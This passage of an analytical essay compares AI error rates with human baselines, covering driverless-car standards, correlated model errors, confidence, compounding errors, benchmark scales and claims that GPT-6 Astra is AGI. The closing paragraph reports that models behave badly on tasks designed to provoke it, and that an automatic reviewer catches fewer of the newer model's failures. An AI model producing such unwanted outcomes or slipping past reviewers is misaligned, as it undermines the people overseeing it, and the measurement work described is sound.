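RAND, an American research organisation, has argued for a lower standard. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) called it sensible to allow driverless cars once they are safer than the average human driver. A year later, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves supported this with a simulation, which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes. They compared early and late release in 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how quickly people would switch, how fast the cars would improve, how much people would drive and how safe ordinary cars would become. This is one example:

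| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release case, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early release saves more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most.

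The 10% advantage itself saves few lives. Suppose human driving would kill 40,000 people a year. If driverless cars that are 10% safer cover 5% of all miles, they save 200 lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer cover half of all miles, they save 18,000. Early release saves more lives mainly because people start switching and the cars start improving sooner.

The argument therefore depends on whether early release really speeds up improvement. Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn mostly by driving many miles on real roads, which small test fleets can't do. If developers could make most of the same progress through simulation and supervised tests, waiting would cost fewer lives. RAND's scenario also hasn't come true for Waymo, which built up its mileage gradually with cars that were, by its own figures and those of IIHS, much more than 10% safer than people. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's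 spouse had co-founded a self-driving company, and said that he had no influence on the research.)

One objection is that a car slightly safer than average could put careful people at more risk. In the example at the start of this section, attentive drivers who switch to a car that is 10% safer than average go from 2 crashes per million miles to 2.6, so total crashes rise if only they switch. Drunk drivers who switch go from 20 crashes per million miles to 2.6. RAND could reply that people who have been drinking have the best reason to take a robotaxi, and that the cars will soon improve. But this does little for the careful driver, or for a pedestrian hit before the cars improve. The British draft partly addresses the objection with a provision that the vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

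Another objection is that the public may demand a bigger margin. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, RAND conceded in its full report that "just better" than average might be too permissive given what people expect of machines. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths in the end. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

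British evidence gives this some support. The Department for Transport cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that setting the standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support, although safety wasn't a priority for many respondents. People in the Department's workshops were more willing to accept "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average. We can't tell from this how large a margin people want, and their answers might change after they have ridden in the cars.

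Most people also think they drive better than average, so a car that barely beats the average seems to them to drive worse than they do. Some are overconfident, but most could be right about their crash rates. Only half of drivers can be better than the median, but RAND's proposal compares cars with the mean, and most drivers could have fewer crashes than that. If the same 5% of people did all the impaired driving in the example, the other 95% would.

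## Whether "humans make mistakes too" excuses a machine

When critics point out an AI system's mistake, its defenders often reply that humans make mistakes too. Written out in full, their argument has three premises:

1. Competent people get a task wrong at some rate.
2. We call these people competent anyway, and we rely on them.
3. The machine gets the task wrong no more often than they do.

Defenders conclude that we should both call the machine competent and rely on it, but a machine can be competent even if we shouldn't rely on it. For example, a hospital would be right to stop a gifted surgeon from operating if the surgeon wouldn't let anyone count the instruments afterward.

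Defenders have a stronger case for the first conclusion. People get about 1.5% of five-digit multiplications wrong, so if occasional wrong products showed that a model only imitates understanding, as some critics argue, they would show the same about people. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, applies a series of such arguments to humans. Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, complains to God that a human with a PhD can't draw a map of Europe from memory, and that another can't work out that two things weighing a pound each weigh the same. He decides that humans only match patterns. God makes the excuses that AI developers make, such as that humans do better with a scratchpad.

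*Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans* (2025) defends models against the complaint that they answer the same question differently each time. A hundred security experts would reach very different assessments of the same system, and so would one expert who assessed it ten times over a few months. Some radiologists likewise contradict their own earlier readings.

These replies rebut the claim that a single mistake proves a machine understands nothing. They don't show that the machine does understand, since it might fail for some other reason.

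The second premise is weaker than it looks, because how much error we accept depends on the alternatives. Nobody would buy a calculator that got 1.5% of multiplications wrong, even though it would be as accurate as a person, because other calculators get them all right. We accept that error rate from people when we have nothing better, and usually when someone else will check the work. The third premise compares only how often people and machines go wrong, which isn't enough to decide whether to rely on them.

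### Equal rates, unequal costs

Suppose a clerk and a program each process 10,000 invoices and get 2% of them wrong. Most errors cost $50 to fix, but a few, such as paying a fraudster, cost $2,000.

| | Errors costing $50 | Errors costing $2,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 190 | 10 | $29,500 |
| Program | 150 | 50 | $107,500 |

The program's errors cost 3.6 times as much as the clerk's. If the mix of errors stayed the same, the program's error rate would have to fall to about 0.55% for the costs to be equal.

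The mix of errors can also favour the machine. By Waymo's figures, its cars outperformed human drivers by a wider margin on crashes with a serious injury or death than on injury crashes in general, so a smaller share of their injury crashes were serious, though there were very few serious ones to count. On Radiology's Last Exam, the mix favoured the radiologists, because the best models fell further behind them once confident wrong answers lost points.

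Google PAIR's *Be accountable for errors*, a guide for designers of AI products, tells developers to consider early on what types of error a system could make and how each would affect the user, and to consider false alarms and missed cases separately. A developer who claims only that a system is "as accurate as a doctor" hasn't said which errors it could make or how they would affect the user.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

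One way to reduce errors is to ask more than one person. Suppose three reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

If the reviewers were instead three identical copies of a program that also errs 5% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same question, the majority would still be wrong 5% of the time.

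Language models usually have some randomness in their answers, so asking the same model repeatedly can help. But *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that a vote among repeated answers from one model converges on that model's most common answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on nine tenths of the questions. On the other tenth, it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. A single attempt will be right on 75% of questions. A vote among many attempts will be right on 90%, and further attempts can't raise that figure, because the model's most common answer to the remaining questions is wrong.

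Using different models would help more if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

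Some of this overlap may come from the tests. Wrong options are often written to be tempting, so two people who missed the same question would probably also pick the same wrong option more often than chance. And when the answer key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, faulty answer keys account for more of their remaining "errors", which could explain part of the link between overlap and accuracy.

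Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, included a comparison with people. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The official answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine models were worth, using the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

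where *k* is the number of voters and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If *φ* is 0, every vote counts in full, and if it is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. On the main set of 1,000 questions *φ* was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Adding any number of models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that the panel would have scored about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The three most closely correlated pairs each consisted of models from different companies, so buying from several suppliers gives less protection than one might expect.

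Other results from 2026 are similar:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user wouldn't know which one to believe.
- In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models gave about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.
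- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at cases where at least one of two models got a GPQA Diamond question wrong. Both gave the same wrong answer in 47% of these cases for one pair of models and in only 2% for another. (The figure is also low when one model is much more accurate than the other, so a low figure doesn't prove that their errors are independent.)

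Defenders can rightly reply that human errors are correlated too. By Kohli's estimate, ten people answering the same kinds of questions were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. People who review spreadsheets tend to miss the same errors. Seeing one another's predictions can also make people's opinions more alike and their combined forecasts worse, according to research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The 0.7% in the three-reviewer example is therefore too optimistic for most real panels.

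Even so, the people in Kohli's comparison were worth about twice as many votes as the models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the majority of people set the official answers. If the models shared a defensible reading that most people didn't, that reading counted as a shared error. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

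There may be better ways to combine models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on prediction-market questions and used past questions to learn how much weight to give each model. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts beat every individual model and all the simple averages. Kohli also tried weighting the votes, but the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would achieve. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why their results differ. A user who wants to learn the weights needs a stock of similar cases with known answers.

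Shared errors also matter when decisions aren't made by vote. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have suited none of the firms, in which case human recruiters would reject them too. But an applicant whom most models underrate is less likely to find a firm that judges them differently.

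### Confidence as a warning

An error does less harm if the person or machine that makes it also signals doubt. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a specialist has time to check 200 of the cases and correct any errors. If the 200 least confident answers include 60 of the errors, 40 remain. If confidence has nothing to do with accuracy, those 200 answers will include only about 20 errors, and 80 will remain.

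Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people, unlike language models, usually give some warning that they may be wrong. Someone who is bad at calculus will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know", while a model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with published human data. In one task, the models answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means the ratings don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

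| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 72% | 66% |
| Average stated confidence | 79% | 86% |
| Right answer had higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 57% |

People were overconfident too, but by less, and their confidence was a better guide to their errors.

Hou and colleagues also found useful information about the models' errors in the probabilities that the models assigned to the two possible answers. In the 41 models where they could best measure these probabilities, they separated right answers from wrong ones 76% of the time, slightly better than people's confidence did. A developer with access to the probabilities could use them to send doubtful cases to a specialist, even if the model's stated confidence is no help.

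The gap in stated confidence was also much smaller among the largest models, averaging 3 percentage points across the nine with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). With so few models, though, the true gap could be much larger or even favour the models. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, such as OpenAI's, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. The results do show that a model can match people's accuracy without giving equally good warnings.

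### Failing at easy tasks

When someone passes a difficult professional exam, we assume that they can also do simpler things the exam didn't test, and we are usually right. It's riskier to assume this about a machine. Hou and colleagues found large gaps on tasks that people find easy:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting colour word: correct | 92.5% | 55.5% |
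| Saying a letter matches the one two places back when it doesn't: errors | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Answering questions about a character with a false belief: correct | 98.3% | 77.2% |

In the letter task, the models could still see the earlier letters, so they had no need to remember them. The nine largest models did much better on the colour task, but their errors on the letter task were still well above the human level. Some models may have misunderstood the instructions, which would itself be a problem for anyone relying on them. On another task, which required pressing a button for one colour and holding back for others, none of the nine largest models pressed it by mistake, while people did so 21% of the time. (The models had no time limit.)

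Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suspects that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to Business Today (2025). To hallucinate here means to state something false with confidence. If he is right, the third premise holds for this kind of error, but users will find it harder to guess when to check.

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 50 models with people's answers in 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning. In the text experiments, the best models' average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but this improvement was much slower than on mathematics and coding tests. Many of the questions had no right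 answer, so these figures don't measure how often models make errors. They suggest that knowing how people think is a less reliable guide to what a model will do than to what a person will do.

### Checks designed for people

Institutions have had a long time to learn how people go wrong. Schneier and Sanders point out that casinos rotate dealers because attention fades, and that hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Double-entry bookkeeping and courts of appeal also catch human mistakes. Fortune (2025) observes that we often can't see how another person reached a decision, but that human mistakes tend to follow familiar patterns.

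Suppose a clerk and a program both make errors in 2% of cases, and a company's checks catch 80% of the clerk's errors but only half of the program's. After checking, 0.4% of the clerk's cases are still wrong, compared with 1% of the program's. The company would be better off with the clerk until it improved its checks or the program's error rate fell below 0.8%.

In January 2025, Schneier and Sanders described AI errors as seemingly random and spread evenly across subjects. For example, a model might handle calculus but say that cabbages eat goats. The studies of shared errors show that many mistakes aren't random, since other models make them too, but they can still look random to a person who wouldn't have made them. A second model is a poor check on the first when both share a misconception, though a human reviewer might notice the mistake immediately.

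Some checks work better on machines than on people. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which would exhaust a person's patience. This should catch occasional errors, but not errors the model makes however the question is worded. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting votes. This is most promising in subjects such as mathematics, where a reviewer can check each step.

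A machine's unfamiliar mistakes can even be useful if a person works alongside it. If two reviewers are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they will both be wrong on 2.1% of questions. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only 0.25%, and when just one of them is wrong, their disagreement will reveal the error. The errors of a person and a machine may be closer to independent than those of two people or two machines, but a hospital would need to measure this before relying on it. The advantage disappears if the person accepts the machine's answer without checking it, and shrinks if the person consults a similar model before deciding.

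### Who answers for a mistake

People who make serious mistakes at work may have to explain themselves, pay compensation or give up their licence. None of this makes sense for a program, so some critics conclude that we shouldn't let it make important decisions even if it makes mistakes less often than people do.

The blog post *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* replies that we can control machines far more strictly than people. We can record everything a computer does and reprogram it at the first sign of trouble, but treating a human driver this way would be intolerable. This is a good reply if the purpose of accountability is to prevent the next mistake. Copying is also an advantage for that purpose, because a developer can send a fix to every copy, while a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one.

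A hospital that uses a company's model usually can't fix it and has to persuade the company to do so. Reprogramming the model also won't compensate a patient who has already been harmed. The hospital may blame the company, the company may blame the doctor who accepted the diagnosis, and the doctor may blame the hospital for buying the system. The model's error rate doesn't determine which of them should pay, but the hospital and the company can agree beforehand in their contract who will.

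## How far each standard moves the bar

A machine that makes one mistake in every hundred steps is accurate enough for a short job, but nearly useless for a long one that nobody checks. So a small gap between two human standards on a single question can become a large one over a day's work.

### How errors accumulate

If a job has *n* steps and each goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of finishing it without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

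| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 2% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a machine do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising the chance of finishing 100 steps from 90% to 99% takes the same cut.

Suppose a developer wants a program to write code as well as people do. By Panko's figures, about 2% of the lines in a programmer's first draft are wrong, compared with 0.2% in the released code. A program that matched the first draft would write 100 lines without an error 13% of the time, while one that matched the released code would do so 82% of the time.

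If the developer can halve the program's error rate every year, getting from 2% to the 0.2% required by a standard that includes checking would take 3.3 years. In the earlier example of the doctor, moving from the ordinary working day (3%) to the rested doctor (2%) would delay the date by only seven months.

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, that nobody corrects them, and that one error spoils the job, none of which is true of real work.

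Errors tend to cluster in certain jobs. If a machine never errs on half of all jobs and has an error rate of 2% per step on the other half, its average is 1%. It then finishes 57% of 100-step jobs without an error, compared with 37% if every step had the same 1% chance of error. The errors in Panko's spreadsheets seem to cluster too. Most of the spreadsheets had between 25 and 50 cells. At 3.9% per cell, independent errors would leave errors in 63% of spreadsheets with 25 cells and 86% of those with 50, but only 51% contained one.

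Bunching also makes second attempts less useful, because the machine keeps failing at the same jobs. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest flagship model, reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks in a software reverse-engineering test in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If its attempts had been independent, it would have failed all four on only 0.02% of tasks, not 0.8%. The difference was much larger for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four, compared with the 96% expected from four independent attempts.

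If the machine or a reviewer catches and fixes a share *c* of the errors, the error rate falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *c*). A machine that errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine tenths of its errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and never checks. A developer can therefore meet a strict standard by improving the checks instead of the first attempt. But the human's work has to be checked too, or the comparison is between the machine's corrected work and a person's first draft.

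Many errors don't matter much. If only one error in ten would ruin the job, the effect is the same as catching nine errors in ten. Sometimes one error also makes the next more likely, as nuclear analysts assume. This makes a bad job worse and harder to repair, but it doesn't change the chance of a perfect job, because the first error has already ruled that out.

### Placing people on the same scale as models

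Error rates per step are rarely available for whole professions, so most estimates of when machines pass people rely on test scores. But a single test is a poor guide to long-run progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, explains that a very good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%, and that models improve so fast that any one test is useful for comparing them only briefly.

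*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests of different difficulty into one scale. Each model gets a capability and each test a difficulty, so we can compare models that never took the same test. In a simplified version, a test-taker with capability *C* scores 1/(1 + e^−(*C* − *D*)) on a test of difficulty *D*. Someone who scores 73% on a test of difficulty 1.5 has a capability of 2.5.

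The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people in 2026 by treating each human group as if it were another model.

| Group | Capability | When models reach it | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 | 2 or 3 |
| Skilled generalist (educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 3 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | No date given | 2 |
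| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) | 2 |

(The average person has two or three scores because the Lab lists one test, TriviaQA, both as removed and as kept.)

On these figures, the choice between the average person and the top performer moves the date by almost five years. The strongest model in the Lab's data, GPT-5, scored 2.81, between the single expert and the committee. The Lab gets its dates by fitting a straight line to the best models' scores, and the dates imply that the line rises about 0.8 points a year. At that pace, it would reach the committee's score around the end of 2025.

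The human positions are much less certain than their decimal places make them look. The top performer's position is based on two scores of 90%, one from the top player on GeoBench, a geography test, and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. High scores are hard to place on the scale. In the simplified formula, raising a score from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to a person's capability, equal to 11 months of progress at the Lab's pace. The forecast's 95% confidence interval, from May 2027 to March 2028, doesn't include this uncertainty about the human score.

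It's also unclear whether the "committee" is a committee. One of its two scores comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where several teams solved 35% between them in four and a half hours. If a problem counted as solved when any team solved it, this is the score of a composite human. The other score, 79.6% on a finance test, is how often experts agreed with one another, not how well they did on the test.

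A deeper problem is that people and models find different things hard. Before calculating these positions, the Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 tests, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense, because people find them easy and models have found them hard. When it put them back, the average person came out above both the skilled generalists and the experts. This implausible result arose because average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, on which they did very well, while the generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests.

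The Lab then tried assuming that educated people would get 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average person, but the average person still came out too high. More human scores would probably help, but one scale can't fully describe both a person who is perfect at visual puzzles and hopeless at graduate chemistry and a model with the opposite profile.

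Removing the eight tests was reasonable for comparing models with experts on technical questions, but it undermines the date for the average person. December 2022 is when models caught up with ordinary people on subjects most people had never studied, in a comparison from which the Lab had removed many of the things ordinary people do well.

### Has the forecast held up?

The October 2027 forecast can't be checked yet, but its assumption of steady progress has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same framework, has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Models that don't reason before answering improved by only 6 points a year. If the best models were improving more slowly before 2024, a single line fitted to both periods would put the top-performer date too late.

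Results in mathematics also suggest that the forecast date may be too late. The Lab named FrontierMath as one of its two hardest tests when it wrote that elite individual performance was still out of reach. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the current version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The human teams scored 35% on different problems, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure Astra's lead, but it is hard to argue that Astra is still behind those teams. OpenAI's results don't include GeoBench or the Lab's other hardest test, which measures how well a system speeds up software.

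### Is the human range narrow or wide?

If all humans are close in ability, a machine that matches the average person will surpass the best one soon afterwards, and the choice of standard will hardly affect the date when machines reach human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to either of them, and that it looks large to us only because we are human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues in *Superintelligence* that human brains have almost the same design, so an engineer who could build the village idiot might not need much more work to build Einstein.

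AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it, at least on particular tasks. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Machines have also often taken decades to get from weak human play to the best human play. The table combines figures from that page and AI Impacts (2020).

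| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

In chess, programs took roughly 40 years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800. If they had climbed steadily, they would have matched the average tournament player (about 1500) 35 years before they matched the world champion.

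ImageNet fits the narrow view better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people, given five guesses for each photograph, had a median error rate of 19%. The better of two people who had practised had an error rate of 5.1%. Programs took more than 14 years to match the untrained people, then three more to pass the trained one. But the trained standard was a single annotator, whose errors depended heavily on dog breeds. Programs would have taken longer to pass a higher human standard, and nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice.

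The similarity of human brains is weaker evidence for a narrow range of intelligence than it seems. The best and worst runners have bodies of nearly the same design, yet one may run a mile four times as fast as the other. AI Impacts also points out that differences between people don't show how hard it is to build a better mind. Harmful mutations would make people vary in intelligence however hard that was, just as breaking a random part can make a machine worse without showing anyone how to improve it. AI Impacts concludes that we can't infer much about the pace of AI progress from human variation alone.

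How long a machine takes to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast developers are improving the machine. The games show that the range can be wide, but not that crossing it must still take decades. On the Policy Lab's scale, models go from the average person to the top performer in about five years. On ARC-AGI-3, they went from below 1% to beating the median finisher on nearly every level in six months. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the timing even if he is wrong about the width. For technical tests, the current evidence suggests that choosing a stricter standard moves the date when machines reach human level by months or a few years.

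### Forecasts that measure different things

Published forecasts of human-level AI seem to offer another way to measure how much the choice of standard matters. Three well-known sources are Metaculus, a forecasting website; the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records; and AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers.

| Forecast | What machines must do | Median date |
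|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the tests for "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the tests for the "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Be able to fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

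The human baseline alone doesn't explain the gaps between these dates. Metaculus's second question, for example, also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so a delay in robotics would push its date back even if the system were already superhuman at every task done on a computer.

The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although both come from the same survey and both questions are about replacing human workers. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they could presumably do every job, so the second date should be little later than the first. Respondents seem to give much later dates when they picture whole occupations than when they picture tasks.

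AI Impacts (2014) lists further choices implicit in the definition. It instructs survey respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt. Without those instructions, a few customers' preference for human waiters could keep AI from ever counting as "human-level".

The Forecasting Research Institute's date is also conditional. Its experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date if that happens was 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later. A better test of the baseline's effect would be to ask the same people about the same tasks and costs, changing only whether the machine had to beat the median professional, the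 90th percentile or the best.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

On 6 September 2026, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Brockman calls AGI "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

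Another of OpenAI's definitions is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, responded by asking "Which humans?", and whether a system meets the definition depends on the answer.

If "human-level" means the level of an average person, there is a good case that Astra reaches it on most tasks that can be tested on a screen. It probably does at least as well as a typical first-time player on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and its 96.0% on the science test GPQA Diamond is far above what an untrained person could score. The case is weaker if the system must have every ability that an average person has. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and nobody appears to have published the same ten-ability profile for Astra.

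OpenAI says Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of its work when a session in the company's coding tool exceeds the amount of text Astra can take in at once. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing things down. That seems right if the notes let the system do what a person's memory does, including remembering things long after a session ends, but whether they do needs testing. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

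Some people set the level lower still. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of performance as separate. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He therefore thinks AGI arrived with those models, years before Astra.

Astra easily beats experts on GPQA Diamond, where the two groups of specialists scored 69.7% and 81.2%. That doesn't establish that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, both tests of practical work, but gives no human scores for either, so professionals might score well above or well below Astra.

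The 72.4% that computer science students scored on the original OSWorld is the wrong baseline for Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. The tasks are different, and OpenAI's figure for Astra includes partial credit. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* places Astra at about the level its title suggests. That is plausible if the standard is the median skilled adult, as in the Levels of AGI, but it can't be confirmed across most tasks because human scores are missing.

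Astra has at least one striking result by the standard of the best humans. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and according to OpenAI, Astra helped lower it to 186. No person had reached that figure before, though people worked with the model. A few results like this don't make a system better than the best person in every field. ARC Prize's own definition, the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", also combines the abilities of many people, because no single person could acquire every human skill.

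Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, judged Astra by ten tasks he had chosen with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had said completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra completes one or two of the ten, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" tangible. It includes laughing at the right moments in a film, which almost everyone can do, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which almost no well-educated adult can. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint is fair if AGI means matching one educated person, but Huang also used a high standard in March, when he defined AGI as the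 ability to create a billion-dollar company.

The rested expert is the hardest standard to apply to Astra, because a rested expert can be trusted with a long job and catches many mistakes before anyone else sees them. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written before Astra's release, Marcus argues that good scores across many tests don't establish reliability. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is a single anecdote about the previous model, but it is the right kind of evidence for this standard.

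OpenAI reports a more systematic result, from computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra. Adding an automatic reviewer cut Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%, so it removed about 80% of the older model's failures but only 25% of Astra's. Astra's remaining failures may be harder to catch, although a drop of 0.6 percentage points could be due to chance. At a rate of 1.8% per task, a system would have about a 16% chance of completing 100 such tasks without an unwanted outcome. Ordinary work should be safer than tasks chosen to cause trouble, but OpenAI doesn't say how often a careful professional would fail on the same tasks.
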